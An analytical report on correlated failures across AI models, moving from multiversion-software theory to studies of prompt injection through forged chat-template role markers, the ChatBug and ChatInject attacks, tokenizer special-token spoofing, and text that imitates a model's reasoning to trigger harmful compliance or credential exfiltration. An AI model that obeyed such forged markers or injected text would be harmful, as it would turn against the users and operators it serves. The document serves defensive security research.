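Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of any problem are simply harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already worked out what follows if that is true. Imagine everybody who might have written the program. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of these people whose version would fail on x. Now pick two of the versions at random and give them the same input. Since nobody copied from anybody, the chance that both fail on that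 input is θ(x)². Over many randomly chosen inputs, the chance of a joint failure is therefore the average of θ²:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

E[θ] is the average failure rate, and E[θ]² is the joint failure rate expected if the systems failed independently. Var(θ) measures how much difficulty varies between inputs. Variance is never negative, so differences in difficulty can only make joint failures more common.

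Suppose that half of the inputs are easy, with θ = 0, and half are harder, with θ = 0.2. Two programs then fail together at a rate of 0.5 × 0² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02. Each program's average failure rate is 0.1, so the joint rate would be only 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 if their failures were independent. The joint rate is higher because if one program fails, the input must be one of the harder ones, so the other program's chance of failing is 0.2 rather than 0.1. The effect grows with the number of programs. Five such programs all fail on one input in 6,250, compared with one in 100,000 if their failures were independent.

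None of these programs shares a fault with another in any useful sense, but a company that saw them fail together sixteen times as often as expected might conclude that they had a common flaw.

Eckhardt and Lee proved that independence holds only if θ is the same for practically every input, and they thought this unlikely in most applications. Making the programs more reliable does not solve the problem, because independence depends on how much θ varies. In one of their examples, a program fails on only 2 inputs in 10,000 on average, and about 99% of inputs never cause a failure in any version. A majority vote still needs 17 versions to get its failure rate below one in a billion, when five would be enough if failures were independent. Adding versions also makes the vote worse on any input where more than half of all versions fail.

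Difficulty in this sense depends on who writes the programs and how. Littlewood and colleagues stress that a different way of developing software would give different values of θ. An input that is hard for programmers who have never studied rounding errors may be easy for those who have.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, used this to show how variety might do better than independence. Suppose one team uses method A and another uses method B, and each method has its own difficulty function. The chance that both programs fail is then

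P(both fail) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

where Cov is the covariance. It is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard under both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard under one tend to be easy under the other. For example, let programs written with method A fail on 15% of one half of the inputs and 5% of the other half, and let method B have the opposite pattern. Each program still fails 10% of the time, but both fail together only 0.75% of the time, which is less than the 1% that independence would give.

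This is encouraging in theory but hard to use. Estimating the difficulty of an input requires many separately written programs, and few projects can produce more than two or three. It is also hard to predict which inputs a method will make easier. Chat models have similar training recipes, so their difficulty functions are probably positively correlated, but we cannot calculate how strongly from the formula.

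### Wrong answers that language models share

Language models are convenient for this kind of study because hundreds of them have already answered the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses answers from two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's (349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions) and Stanford's HELM (71 models and 14,042 questions). It also uses 20 models' ratings of how well job applicants' CVs fitted job descriptions.

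Two accurate models will agree on most questions because both are right. Kim and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that both models got wrong, and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer. On HELM, where each question has three wrong options, pairs of models agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time for random choice. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, they agreed 42.3% of the time on average, compared with 12.7% for random choice. Every pair of models on Hugging Face agreed more often than chance, as did 97.5% of the pairs on HELM.

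They then estimated how much various features of a pair add to this agreement, holding the others constant.

| Feature of the pair | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 percentage points | +2.2 percentage points |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 percentage points | Not recorded consistently |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 percentage points | +13.5 percentage points |

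These effects are modest compared with the overall level of agreement. Two Hugging Face models of average accuracy still share about 40% of their wrong answers when they come from different companies and have different architectures. Buying from another vendor therefore helps only a little. Two models may also be more closely related than their makers have disclosed. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

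The job applications show how such agreement could affect applicants. Suppose that 20 employers each use a randomly chosen model to rank applicants, and each interviews the top quarter. About 20% of applicants then get no interview anywhere, compared with only about 0.3% if the rankings were random and independent. But some of the rejected applicants may be badly suited to the job, in which case the models agree because they are right. An employer cannot tell from agreement alone whether the models are right or share a mistake.

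The same difficulty affects the leaderboard results. Kim and colleagues calculate their baseline as if every wrong option were equally attractive, but the writers of exam questions usually try to include a tempting one. If three quarters of the models that miss a question choose the tempting option, and the rest divide evenly between the other two wrong options, then two models that fail independently will choose the same wrong answer 59% of the time, which is almost exactly the average on HELM. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure ignores differences in how hard questions are and in how close wrong answers are to correct.

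### Similarity rises with accuracy

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a more elaborate measure, which they call CAPA. It uses the probability that each model gives to every possible answer, so it can distinguish a confident choice from a near tie. The observed agreement, c_obs, is the chance that the two models would give the same answer if each picked one according to its probabilities. The expected agreement, c_exp, is what one would get from two independent models with the same accuracy, if their mistakes were spread evenly over the wrong options. The measure is then

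CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

A score of 0 means the models agree as often as expected from their accuracy. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative score means they agree less than expected. For example, two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions should agree on about 65% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, the score is (0.80 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), roughly 0.4.

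Goel and colleagues divided 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow requests, than among base models.

Shared errors also matter when one model marks another's answers, as is now common, because a judge that shares a model's misconception will tend to mark the mistake as correct. The researchers had nine models judge the free-text answers of others, and every judge gave better marks to models more similar to itself, even after an adjustment for accuracy. For instance, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version of the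 test, by 51% to 41%.

The finding that more accurate models make more similar mistakes is harder to interpret. As models improve, they stop missing the easy questions, and those they still miss may have tempting wrong answers. Better models could then make more similar mistakes without sharing anything new. Goel and colleagues considered this, found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, and concluded that difficulty did not explain much of the rise. This is somewhat reassuring, but their measure does not assign each question its own difficulty.

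### What remains after allowing for difficulty

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, did give each question its own difficulty, and most of the excess agreement disappeared. Their argument is about the null model, the statistical assumption about how much agreement to expect if systems fail independently. Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues allow for how accurate the models are, and then count further agreement as evidence that they are too alike. Jo and colleagues also allow for how hard the questions are, using a method from educational testing called item response theory. In its simplest form,

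P(correct) = Φ(a × s + d)

where s is the ability of the model, d is how easy the question is, a is how much ability matters on that question, and Φ turns the result into a probability. A computer chooses the values that best fit all the answers. The researchers then look at how far each model's actual results differ from the predictions, and whether two models tend to differ from them on the same questions. If two models each had a 95% chance of answering correctly and both got it wrong, that suggests a common weakness. If each had only a 10% chance, there is nothing surprising about two wrong answers.

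Jo and colleagues applied this method to 72 models on HELM and 451 on Hugging Face. They treated each answer option as a separate item, so the method can also allow for tempting wrong answers. The correlations between models were much smaller than under the earlier null models, and for some pairs they went from strongly positive to slightly negative. To check that accounting for difficulty caused the drop, they also fitted a version in which every question was equally easy. The correlations were high again, slightly higher than those from the two earlier methods.

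A second experiment by the same researchers shows why it would be premature to conclude that the models are much more independent than people had thought. They fitted the null model to only the OpenAI models on HELM. These models probably have a lot in common, yet they looked uncorrelated. As the researchers added models from other companies and refitted the null model, the correlation among the OpenAI models appeared.

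They repeated this with systems they built themselves. They trained 40 random forests, models that predict by combining many simple decision trees, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. On their own, the random forests also appeared uncorrelated. Their similarity became visible only when the researchers added 17 models of two other types, and then 25 artificial ones whose answers were right or wrong by chance.

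The method can miss a defect shared by every model in the comparison because it has to infer a question's difficulty from the models' answers. Suppose ten models all miss a question because of the same defect. If the comparison includes no other models, the best available explanation is that the question is very hard, and ten wrong answers to a very hard question are no evidence of a defect. If ten different models all answer it correctly, the question cannot be that hard, which suggests that the first ten may share a defect.

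More complicated null models do not solve this. Jo and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible one can account for any pattern of agreement. In the extreme case, the null model could give each AI model its own chance of success on each question, set to 1 if it answered correctly and 0 if it did not. Everything would then look independent, and the analysis would be worthless. Researchers therefore have to decide in advance which kinds of agreement to treat as normal, depending on the purpose of the study. Jo and colleagues recommend trying several reasonable null models and looking for an explanation if the results differ.

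Jo and colleagues compared models on two leaderboards, HELM and Hugging Face, and reached different conclusions about each. On HELM, the models differed mainly in overall accuracy. The researchers could not tell whether this meant that the models fail independently after allowing for difficulty, or that they are all too similar for the comparison to reveal anything. On Hugging Face, the models fell into two clusters that did not correspond closely to accuracy or to subjects such as mathematics and reading, but corresponded better to who made the models and which family they belonged to. Jo and colleagues therefore concluded that there is some monoculture on Hugging Face.

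This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that models from the same company, or with the same architecture, make more similar mistakes. Question difficulty is less likely to explain that finding than to explain the overall level of agreement, because related and unrelated pairs of models answered the same questions, and a hard question should increase agreement in both. The finding that more accurate models make more similar mistakes is less certain, because those models get a different and probably harder set of questions wrong.

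The estimates of difficulty also depend partly on wording. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) fitted similar statistical models to the same mathematics problems in several languages. How sharply a problem separated strong AI models from weak ones in one language was a poor guide to how sharply it did so in another, with an average correlation of only 0.10. A chat template also changes the text around a question, so estimates made with one template may not hold for another.

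### What the leaderboards say about chat conventions

None of these studies of shared errors measured the effect of chat templates or role schemes. Kim and colleagues recorded which company made each model, but a company's models usually share much more than role tags. They may share training data, staff and earlier versions of the same model, and any of these could cause them to make similar mistakes.

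Goel and colleagues' comparison of base and instruction-tuned models comes closer, and suggests that something in assistant training makes assistants' mistakes more alike. But like the creative-writing experiment described earlier, it cannot separate the effect of the chat template from that of the rest of the training.

Another problem with multiple-choice questions is that they mostly test knowledge and reasoning and rarely require a model to decide whose instructions to follow. A model could answer all 14,042 questions on HELM correctly and still obey an instruction hidden in a web page. Two models with very different gaps in their knowledge could both obey it. The rate of shared wrong answers, whether high or low, is therefore little evidence about whether models share a weakness in handling roles.

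Averages are also a poor guide to attacks, because attackers choose their inputs. Even if all the models failed only on the same one input in a million, an attacker who found it could defeat them all. Security researchers therefore need to know whether any inputs have θ close to 1, and how hard those inputs are to find. One approach is to count how many different attacks it takes to break a whole group of models.

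The problem of the uniform group is particularly serious for chat conventions. Nearly all leading chat models learn from lists of messages labeled with roles. If that format caused some kind of error, they would all tend to make it, and a statistician would probably conclude that the task was hard. Adding another vendor's chat model to the comparison would not help, because it would use the same format.

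A better test would change the convention and keep everything else the same, as the Wisconsin researchers did with corn. A developer could train several copies of one base model on the same conversations, using the same role tags for some copies and different tags for others, and then give them all the same questions and attacks. If copies with the same tags failed together more often than copies with different tags, the tags would be at least part of the cause. Changing the tags on a finished model would take less work, but the results would be harder to interpret because a model often does worse with a format it has not learned.

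## Message markers as a shared weak point

Attacks on finished models are a rougher test of whether role tags make models fail together. If models from different vendors share a weakness in how they read role tags, an attack that imitates one vendor's tags should also work on another vendor's model. Chang and colleagues tried this on nine models. The attack usually lost most of its effectiveness when the tags came from another vendor, but there were important exceptions.

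### Why a model obeys a marker

In the railway example, suppose somebody has tampered with the timetable so that the program's reply contains text resembling the end of the tool message and the start of a new message from the traveller. The model cannot check who wrote each part of its input. It learned in training to act on text that follows a user marker, so it may act on the inserted text too.

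An outsider can also remove or alter the format instead of imitating it. Models learn to refuse harmful requests in conversations with a particular format, so they may refuse less reliably when that format is missing or altered.

A forged marker can gain authority in two ways. Many tokenizers give it the number reserved for the genuine marker, even if the characters come from a web page. The model may also recognise the marker from its spelling. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) separated these two effects in four families of open models. The researchers gave each model identical text and changed only whether the forged markers arrived as reserved tokens or as ordinary pieces of words. Spelling out a marker takes more tokens, so they split ordinary words in the other version to keep the token counts equal.

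Llama-3.1-8B obeyed the injected instruction in 98% of cases with reserved tokens and in 40% without them. The gap was between 39 and 66 percentage points for Llama, GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS-36B, but at most 8 for Qwen3-8B, which could still infer from the text that a new message seemed to have begun. When the researchers suppressed Qwen's reasoning, its gap grew to 50 points. In each of three comparisons, the instruction-tuned model favoured the reserved tokens more than its base model did. Assistant training therefore seems to account for part of these tokens' influence.

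Each tokenizer reserves its own numbers for message markers. Unless two vendors use the same string, one vendor's marker reaches the other's model as ordinary text and can affect it only by looking like a marker. This is a reason to expect forged markers to transfer poorly between vendors, except among models that use ChatML or something close to it.

### ChatBug

Jiang and colleagues' 2024 work on ChatBug was the first large study of this weakness. It covered eight models: Vicuna, Mistral, Llama-2, Llama-3, GPT-3.5, Gemini, Claude 2.1 and Claude 3. The researchers sent them 520 harmful requests, some in the normal format and some in altered ones. One group of attacks removed or replaced the markers. The other put text in the space reserved for the assistant's reply, so that the model continued an answer it appeared to have started.

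A separate moderation model judged the replies. In the normal format, the share of harmful replies ranged from zero for several models to 23% for Mistral. With the most effective alteration for each model, it ranged from 36% for Llama-2 to 95% for Vicuna. Jiang and colleagues concluded that chat templates had given all eight models a common vulnerability.

Jiang and colleagues' results for individual attacks suggest that the markers themselves were not what the eight models had in common. When ChatML replaced each model's own template, Llama-3 gave harmful replies to 0.2% of requests, Llama-2 to 3% and Mistral to 9%, which was lower than Mistral's rate in its own format. Only Vicuna was badly affected, at 38%. The researchers infer that safety training carries over from one template to another. Removing the markers altogether did more harm, with rates between 13% and 56% on the four open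 models.

The attacks that worked on all eight models exploited the space for the assistant's reply. Any model that continues a half-written answer may have this weakness, whatever its tags look like, so the weakness lies in the convention itself, much like the dangerous features in email standards. A vendor can reduce the risk by not letting outsiders write in that space. GPT-3.5, which the researchers reached through Microsoft's cloud, was the only closed model whose whole format they could change.

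Jiang and colleagues also tried to remove the weakness from Vicuna by fine-tuning it on examples of the attacks. After 20 passes through the examples, the highest success rate of any attack they tried fell from 89% to about 6%. But Vicuna's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability marked out of ten, fell from 6.28 to 6.02. They regard this as a significant loss, because it took Vicuna from about the level of the largest Llama-2 chat model to below that of the smallest. With only five passes, the score was 6.15, but one attack still succeeded a third of the time. They tried this on only one small model, and some of the loss may come from the additional fine-tuning itself rather than from the content of the examples.

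*TemplateFuzz* (Shen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) later repeated the ChatBug attacks on twelve open models, with uneven results. The best variant for each model succeeded about 43% of the time on average, but only 22% on the six largest models. Removing the markers succeeded on 6% of requests to Qwen2.5-7B and 73% of those to DeepSeek-7B. Removing them also made Llama-3-8B much worse at ordinary exam questions, so harmful answers obtained this way might be useless to an attacker.

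These lower figures are not proof of safety. An automatic search by Shen and colleagues found altered templates that succeeded about 90% of the time on average across the same twelve models. But the search looked for a separate template for each model, so it is weak evidence that one attack would defeat them all. And anyone who can change an open model's template is usually running the model themselves, and has other ways to remove its safety training. (A malicious template file that somebody else installs is a different matter.)

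### One vendor's markers against another vendor's model

Chang and colleagues devised ChatInject, a prompt injection that disguises an instruction in a tool's output as messages from higher-ranking speakers. They tested it on two benchmarks. InjecAgent checks whether an agent that has read a poisoned tool result then uses a tool the attacker named. AgentDojo gives the agent longer tasks, which in this study involved banking, travel and Slack, a workplace messaging service. It counts an attack as successful only if the agent carries out the whole injected task.

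They tested each of six open models with the instruction as plain text, disguised with the model's own template, and disguised with each of the other five models' templates. The table gives the success rates, with the results for the other five templates averaged.

| Target model | InjecAgent: own template | InjecAgent: other five | InjecAgent: plain text | AgentDojo: own template | AgentDojo: other five | AgentDojo: plain text |
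|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 39.4% | 9.8% | 8.6% | 54.8% | 29.0% | 17.5% |
| GPT-oss | 14.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 51.4% | 3.6% | 0.3% |
| Llama-4 | 79.3% | 21.8% | 50.1% | 19.0% | 7.4% | 1.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 57.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 20.3% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.3% | 26.5% | 15.6% | 29.3% | 8.2% | 5.9% |
| Grok-2 | 16.6% | 6.3% | 16.4% | 19.3% | 2.5% | 6.2% |
| Mean | 46% | 11% | 15% | 32% | 9% | 5% |

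All six models were more likely to obey injected instructions when these used forged markers from the model's own format than when they were plain text, although the difference was negligible for Grok-2 on InjecAgent. Chang and colleagues point out that Grok-2's template has only light separators between speakers, which may give a forged message less authority. Nearly all of these models therefore share the weakness, but each responds mainly to its own format.

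Putting injected instructions in another vendor's message markers did little to make models obey them. On InjecAgent, these foreign markers were less effective on average than plain text, but only because of Llama-4, which obeyed half of the plain-text instructions and far fewer of those in a foreign format. The other five models obeyed 9% of instructions with foreign markers and 8% of those in plain text. Only three of the 30 pairings of a model with a foreign template beat plain text by more than one percentage point.

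The AgentDojo results are more worrying. Of the 30 pairings, 21 beat plain text, and the average rose from 5% to 9%. Most pairings still fell far short of the model's own template. GLM-4.5, for instance, followed 20% of instructions in its own format and at most 3.3% in any other model's.

These differences would protect most of the other models fairly well against an attacker who knew only one vendor's format. But the protection is accidental, and it varies between pairs of formats.

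### Similar templates carry the attack further

Qwen-3 and Kimi-K2 come from different Chinese companies, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. Attacks using Kimi's markers succeeded on Qwen 36% of the time on InjecAgent and 47% on AgentDojo, nearly as often as attacks using Qwen's own. Attacks using Qwen's markers succeeded on Kimi 54% of the time on InjecAgent and 16% on AgentDojo, compared with 67% and 29% for Kimi's own. The two models' chat templates end messages with the same marker and begin them with similar ones. Without this pair, the average success rate for attacks using another model's template falls from 11% to 8% on InjecAgent and from 9% to 7% on AgentDojo.

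Chang and colleagues measured similarity by joining each template's role tags into one string and giving it to a model. They averaged the model's internal representation over the tokens and scaled the result to length one. If E(A) and E(B) are the vectors for two templates, then

similarity(A, B) = E(A) · E(B)

This is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so 1 means they point in the same direction. The same two templates may score differently on another model, which is appropriate here because the question is how the target model represents a foreign template.

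For the three models examined, attacks on AgentDojo tended to succeed more often when they used markers from a more similar model. From most to least similar to Qwen, the other models were Kimi, GPT-oss, Llama-4, GLM-4.5 and Grok-2, and their markers succeeded 47%, 36%, 27%, 15% and 19% of the time, so only the last two were out of order. On InjecAgent the relationship looks more like a threshold. Kimi's markers succeeded 36% of the time, while the other four each succeeded 3% to 4% of the time, less often than plain text.

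The comparison has several limitations. The researchers lacked the resources to compute similarities with the full-sized models, so they used smaller related models. With only three target models and a few templates for each, one close pair has a large effect on the trend. Similarity may also be a proxy for another factor. On InjecAgent, Kimi obeyed 40% of the instructions in Llama-4's format, whereas Llama-4 obeyed fewer instructions in Kimi's format than in plain text. Similarity between two templates is roughly symmetric, so part of this difference must come from how readily each model obeys forged messages of any kind.

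Qwen's template is ChatML, which is widely used. On the three closed models that Chang and colleagues tested, GPT-4o, Grok-3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, it raised the average attack success rate from 4% to 30% on InjecAgent and from 8% to 24% on AgentDojo. This is the strongest evidence in the study that an attack using a widely copied format can work across vendors.

### Why closed models were easier to reach

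The closed models were generally more susceptible to foreign markers than the open ones. Across the six open models' templates, attacks on the closed models succeeded 14% of the time on InjecAgent and 16% on AgentDojo. Some templates come from the same company as the target, as with GPT-oss and GPT-4o or Grok-2 and Grok-3. Without those two pairings, the success rate is about 13% on each benchmark, still well above the rate for plain-text attacks.

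This is why Chang and colleagues suspect that closed models' templates resemble those of open ones, but the individual results only loosely fit that explanation. On InjecAgent, attacks on Grok-3 succeeded most often with the markers of Gemma-3, a Google model, at 51%, compared with 20% with the markers of Grok-3's own predecessor. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded more often with Qwen's markers than with GPT-oss's on one benchmark and less often on the other. On AgentDojo, five of the seven templates were less effective than plain text in attacks on Gemini.

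A closed model may also recognise a format it has never used. ChatML has been public since 2023, so pages and programs containing it are probably in many companies' training data. Ye and colleagues also found that models identify the speaker partly by style. A successful attack therefore does not show that two vendors use the same tags, though the distinction hardly matters to a company whose agent obeys the attack.

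### Rough copies and several formats at once

An attacker does not need to imitate a template perfectly. Chang and colleagues randomly altered 10% of the characters in the forged markers, and the attack still worked better than plain text on Qwen-3, GPT-oss and Llama-4. Software that deletes only exact copies of known markers would therefore miss many of these attempts.

However, when the researchers replaced the characters with others that look the same to a person but have different computer codes, success on AgentDojo fell from 55% to 18% for Qwen-3, from 51% to 0.3% for GPT-oss and from 17% to 1.5% for Llama-4. These lower rates are practically the same as those for plain text.

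Rough copies of the markers worked even better in a more recent test. Yang, Jang and Lim (2026), in *Nameless Tokenization*, gave five models simple language tasks with an instruction hidden in the material. The models came from five vendors and included Gemma 4, Ministral 3 and Qwen3.8. They obeyed the instruction 62% of the time when it was plain, 93% of the time when it came with a misspelled copy of their own markers, and almost always when the copy was exact. The instruction was only to repeat a short code, so these rates are weak evidence of how often the models would do something harmful. Each copy also imitated the target model's own format, so the test does not measure transfer between vendors.

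The attacker can also combine several vendors' formats in one message. Chang and colleagues tried this with the templates of all six open models on the same three targets. The combination beat plain text every time, and its success varied less than that of a single template chosen at random. Adding more templates did not weaken the attack much. But the mixture always included the target's own template, so the experiment does not show whether the attack works against a model whose format is secret.

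Having different chat templates protects open models much less because vendors publish the templates. An attacker usually has to find a separate flaw in each operating system, but can simply look up each open model's template. There are also few templates to cover. Even weak address randomisation offers thousands of memory layouts, while an attacker could fit the popular chat formats in one message. Different templates will likely make a careless attack fail on most models, but they probably won't stop an attacker who covers them all.

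### Newer models

The models in the ChatInject table date from 2024 and 2025. Several studies have repeated parts of the table, but no one seems to have repeated all of it with the leading models of 2026.

*Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (Deng, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested seven closed models, including GPT-4.1, Qwen3-Max and Gemini-3-Flash, and the open DeepSeek-V3.2 on AgentDojo. Its version of ChatInject succeeded 38% of the time on average, slightly less than the 40% for an attack in ordinary language. Attacks using the template of a related open model succeeded 54% of the time, and those using computer-optimised templates reached 80%.

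This supports the idea that attackers can exploit closed models using the markup of related open models, but the advantage over ordinary language was much smaller than Chang and colleagues had found, and it varied widely. In the most complex of the four settings, a related template succeeded on Qwen-Flash 40% of the time, while neither that method nor ChatInject succeeded more than 2% of the time on Gemini-3-Flash. Deng and colleagues also tried their optimised templates on 942 commercial agents within one large technology company's infrastructure and found 70 distinct vulnerabilities.

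Models can react differently to the same markers. In *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts*, Rashidi (2026) tested seven marker styles, including a control with no markers, on three OpenAI models and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-4.1 mini followed the injected instruction in 96% of trials, while Claude Haiku resisted almost every time. GPT-4o mini obeyed only 15% of instructions in ChatML, OpenAI's own format, but all of those marked with "Human" and "Assistant" labels, a style associated with Anthropic. OpenAI may have trained the model to distrust ChatML inside a message. If so, a vendor can make a familiar format less dangerous without changing it, but the protection may not extend to other formats. The test was small, and Rashidi sent each conversation as a single user message, so the forged markers did not appear alongside genuine ones.

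Robustness varied between models in a public competition where attackers could use any method. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports about 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models, with success rates of 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some general strategies worked on several model families, but participants could reuse attacks that had succeeded on another model, which may exaggerate how well the attacks transfer.

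Tokenizers have a more uniform weakness. Yang and colleagues examined 256 popular open chat models and found that every model's tokenizer could convert an outsider's text into the reserved tokens for genuine markers. A common setting is meant to prevent this, but 57% of the tokenizers were still vulnerable with it on, mainly because it doesn't cover markers for tool use and reasoning. With the setting on, 85% of Qwen models remained vulnerable, compared with none from Meta, Google or OpenAI.

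Yang and colleagues propose a tokenizer that can never produce a reserved token from an outsider's text. It works with any chat template and does not alter the text. When the system message also told the model to treat the user's text as data, the tokenizer cut the success rate of a forged user message from 98% to 50% on Llama-3.1 and from 99% to 23% on Ministral 3. It made no difference on gpt-oss, which obeyed almost every time. Without that instruction, the five models still obeyed 93% of forged user messages on average. The success rate of forged system messages rose from 47% to 68%, because the text of the markers remained in the conversation and still influenced the models.

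## Roles and ways of speaking that models have in common

Forged role tags usually work much less well on another vendor's model, but vendors' roles are more alike than their tags. Nearly every chat model has to distinguish between text from users, text from tools and its own text. If models do this partly by writing style, an attacker could imitate one of these sources without knowing any vendor's chat template.

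Ye and colleagues argue that prompt injection generally works through what they call role confusion, in which a model attributes text to the speaker it sounds like and gives it that speaker's authority. A model may therefore obey a request on a web page because the request reads like something a user would write.

### Text that sounds like the model's own reasoning

Models that reason before they answer learn in training to act on their own conclusions. Ye and colleagues tested whether models would also act on an outsider's text that imitated their reasoning. Their main experiments covered six OpenAI models: gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, o4-mini and three sizes of GPT-5. On a standard set of 313 harmful requests, asking directly or using ordinary jailbreaks succeeded at most 4% of the time. Imitation reasoning succeeded more than 80% of the time on o4-mini and the gpt-oss models, and between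 17% and 52% of the time on the GPT-5 models.

The researchers also asked agents to summarise web pages containing a hidden instruction to upload a file of secret credentials. The instruction alone worked 26% of the time on gpt-oss-20b and at most 2% on the other models. With imitation reasoning added, it worked 56% to 70% of the time on every model.

The quality of the argument hardly mattered. Plainly absurd justifications succeeded about as often as plausible ones, at 60% and 63%. But when another model reworded the text to keep the argument and remove the characteristic style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%, with a large drop on every model. On gpt-oss-20b, replacing one recurring pair of words cut the rate from 61% to 42%. Rewording can change more than style, but since absurd arguments also work, a slightly weaker argument is unlikely to explain so large a drop.

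### What the role probes measure

A model might obey such text because it mistakes the text for its own reasoning, or because it finds an outsider's argument persuasive. To find out which, Ye and colleagues looked at the model's activations, the numbers it computes for each token as it reads. They trained role probes, which are simple classifiers that estimate a token's role from its activations. For a token with activations h, the probability of role r is

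P(r | h) = exp(wᵣ · h + bᵣ) / Σₖ exp(wₖ · h + bₖ)

where training sets the weights w and the offset b for each role, and the sum runs over all the roles.

To train the probes, the researchers took 250 passages of web text for each model and put each passage in the tags for five roles: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. The words were the same every time, so the probes could learn only how the tags changed the activations. In real conversations, user messages have user tags and also sound like users, so nobody could tell which of the two a probe had learned to detect.

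They then tried the probes on a short conversation about growing tomatoes, in which gpt-oss-20b reasoned about a user's questions and answered them. With the correct tags, the average probability of being reasoning was 85% for the reasoning passages, 3% for the user's text and 5% for the assistant's answers. For the reasoning passages, it was 83% with no tags and 85% with the whole conversation inside user tags. In the latter case, the probe gave these passages only a 2% probability of coming from the user.

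The result without tags is surprising, because a probe that has learned only the effect of tags should have nothing to detect. It suggests that the model represents "tagged as reasoning" and "written like reasoning" in much the same way. The result with user tags suggests that style has more influence than tags when the two conflict. But this was one conversation with one model, and a probe captures only part of what the activations contain, so the model may also represent the genuine tags in a way that the probe misses.

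A larger test used 200 conversations and four models. The researchers put user-written text in user tags, then put the same text in tool tags, as if it had come from a web page.

| Model | Vendor | Probability of "user" in user tags | Probability of "user" in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | 99.7% | 87.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 88.2% | 85.2% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | NVIDIA | 88.1% | 78.7% |
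| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Alibaba | 83.6% | 75.7% |

The probability of "tool" stayed below 20% for every model, even though all of this text was in tool tags. If the tags determined these probabilities, the last column would be close to zero.

### From confusion to obedience

Ye and colleagues ran 1,000 trials on gpt-oss-20b to test whether the model's confusion about who wrote a command predicts whether it follows the command. They hid the same harmful command in web pages and varied only the text immediately around it, which sometimes suggested a particular speaker. They then measured how strongly the model represented the command as coming from a user. The attack succeeded in 2% of trials in the group with the lowest scores and 70% in the group with the highest. The score still predicted success after the researchers accounted for cases where the surrounding text openly attributed the command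 to the user. In their statistical model, each increase of ten percentage points in the score multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8.

This is good evidence that the probes measure something important, but weaker evidence that confusion alone causes the attacks to succeed, since some surrounding text may also make a command easier to notice.

A model that confuses who is speaking does not always obey a hidden instruction. In gpt-oss-120b, the probes classified most user-style text in tool tags as a user's words, yet the model obeyed the ordinary hidden instruction at most 2% of the time. Ye and colleagues think such models have memorised what common attacks look like without learning to tell who is speaking. That would explain why people who keep adjusting their attacks can defeat models with nearly perfect benchmark scores.

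Some attacks may also succeed without much role confusion. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) compares five ways of detecting prompt injections from the internal state of Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4. One is an adapted role probe that measures how much the text resembles a system message. Given a successful attack and a harmless text, the probe scored the attack higher 82% of the time on Qwen and 80% on Gemma, where guessing would give 50%. For failed attacks, the figures were 63% and 76%. Role confusion is therefore associated with success on these models too, but a measure of how far the model's attention had moved away from the user's task detected successful attacks better, at 95% and 89%.

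Gupta and Tembey also describe an earlier study of Qwen3-8B. In 47% of 634 cases where a probe had detected an injection, the model explicitly recognised the risk but did not defend itself. Such a model may correctly identify an instruction as coming from a web page. Similarly, *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes models that internally give too much weight to a lower-ranking request.

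### How far the weakness extends across vendors

The six models in the main attack experiments all came from OpenAI, so they are closer to one case than to six. In an appendix, Ye and colleagues tried the same kind of attack on models from three Chinese companies. It succeeded 92% of the time on GLM-4.6, 84% on Kimi-K2 and 74% on MiniMax-M2. The attack therefore works across vendors, but the rewording experiment and the 1,000 trials covered only OpenAI models. For other vendors, the evidence that style outweighs tags comes mainly from the probes of Nemotron and Qwen.

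A distinctive style of reasoning might protect a vendor in the same way as distinctive tags. But Ye and colleagues noticed that several model families now reason in a similar style, so the same examples of reasoning could represent most of them.

Users' writing style is even harder to vary. A vendor can introduce new role tags with its next model, but it cannot change how its customers write, and many write the same way to several vendors' models. If style matters more than tags, giving each model different tags will do little to stop one attack from working on many of them.

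But style does not always outweigh tags. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, adding forged markers to plain text usually had a large effect when the markers copied the model's own format. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that models use both style and tags, in proportions that vary by model.

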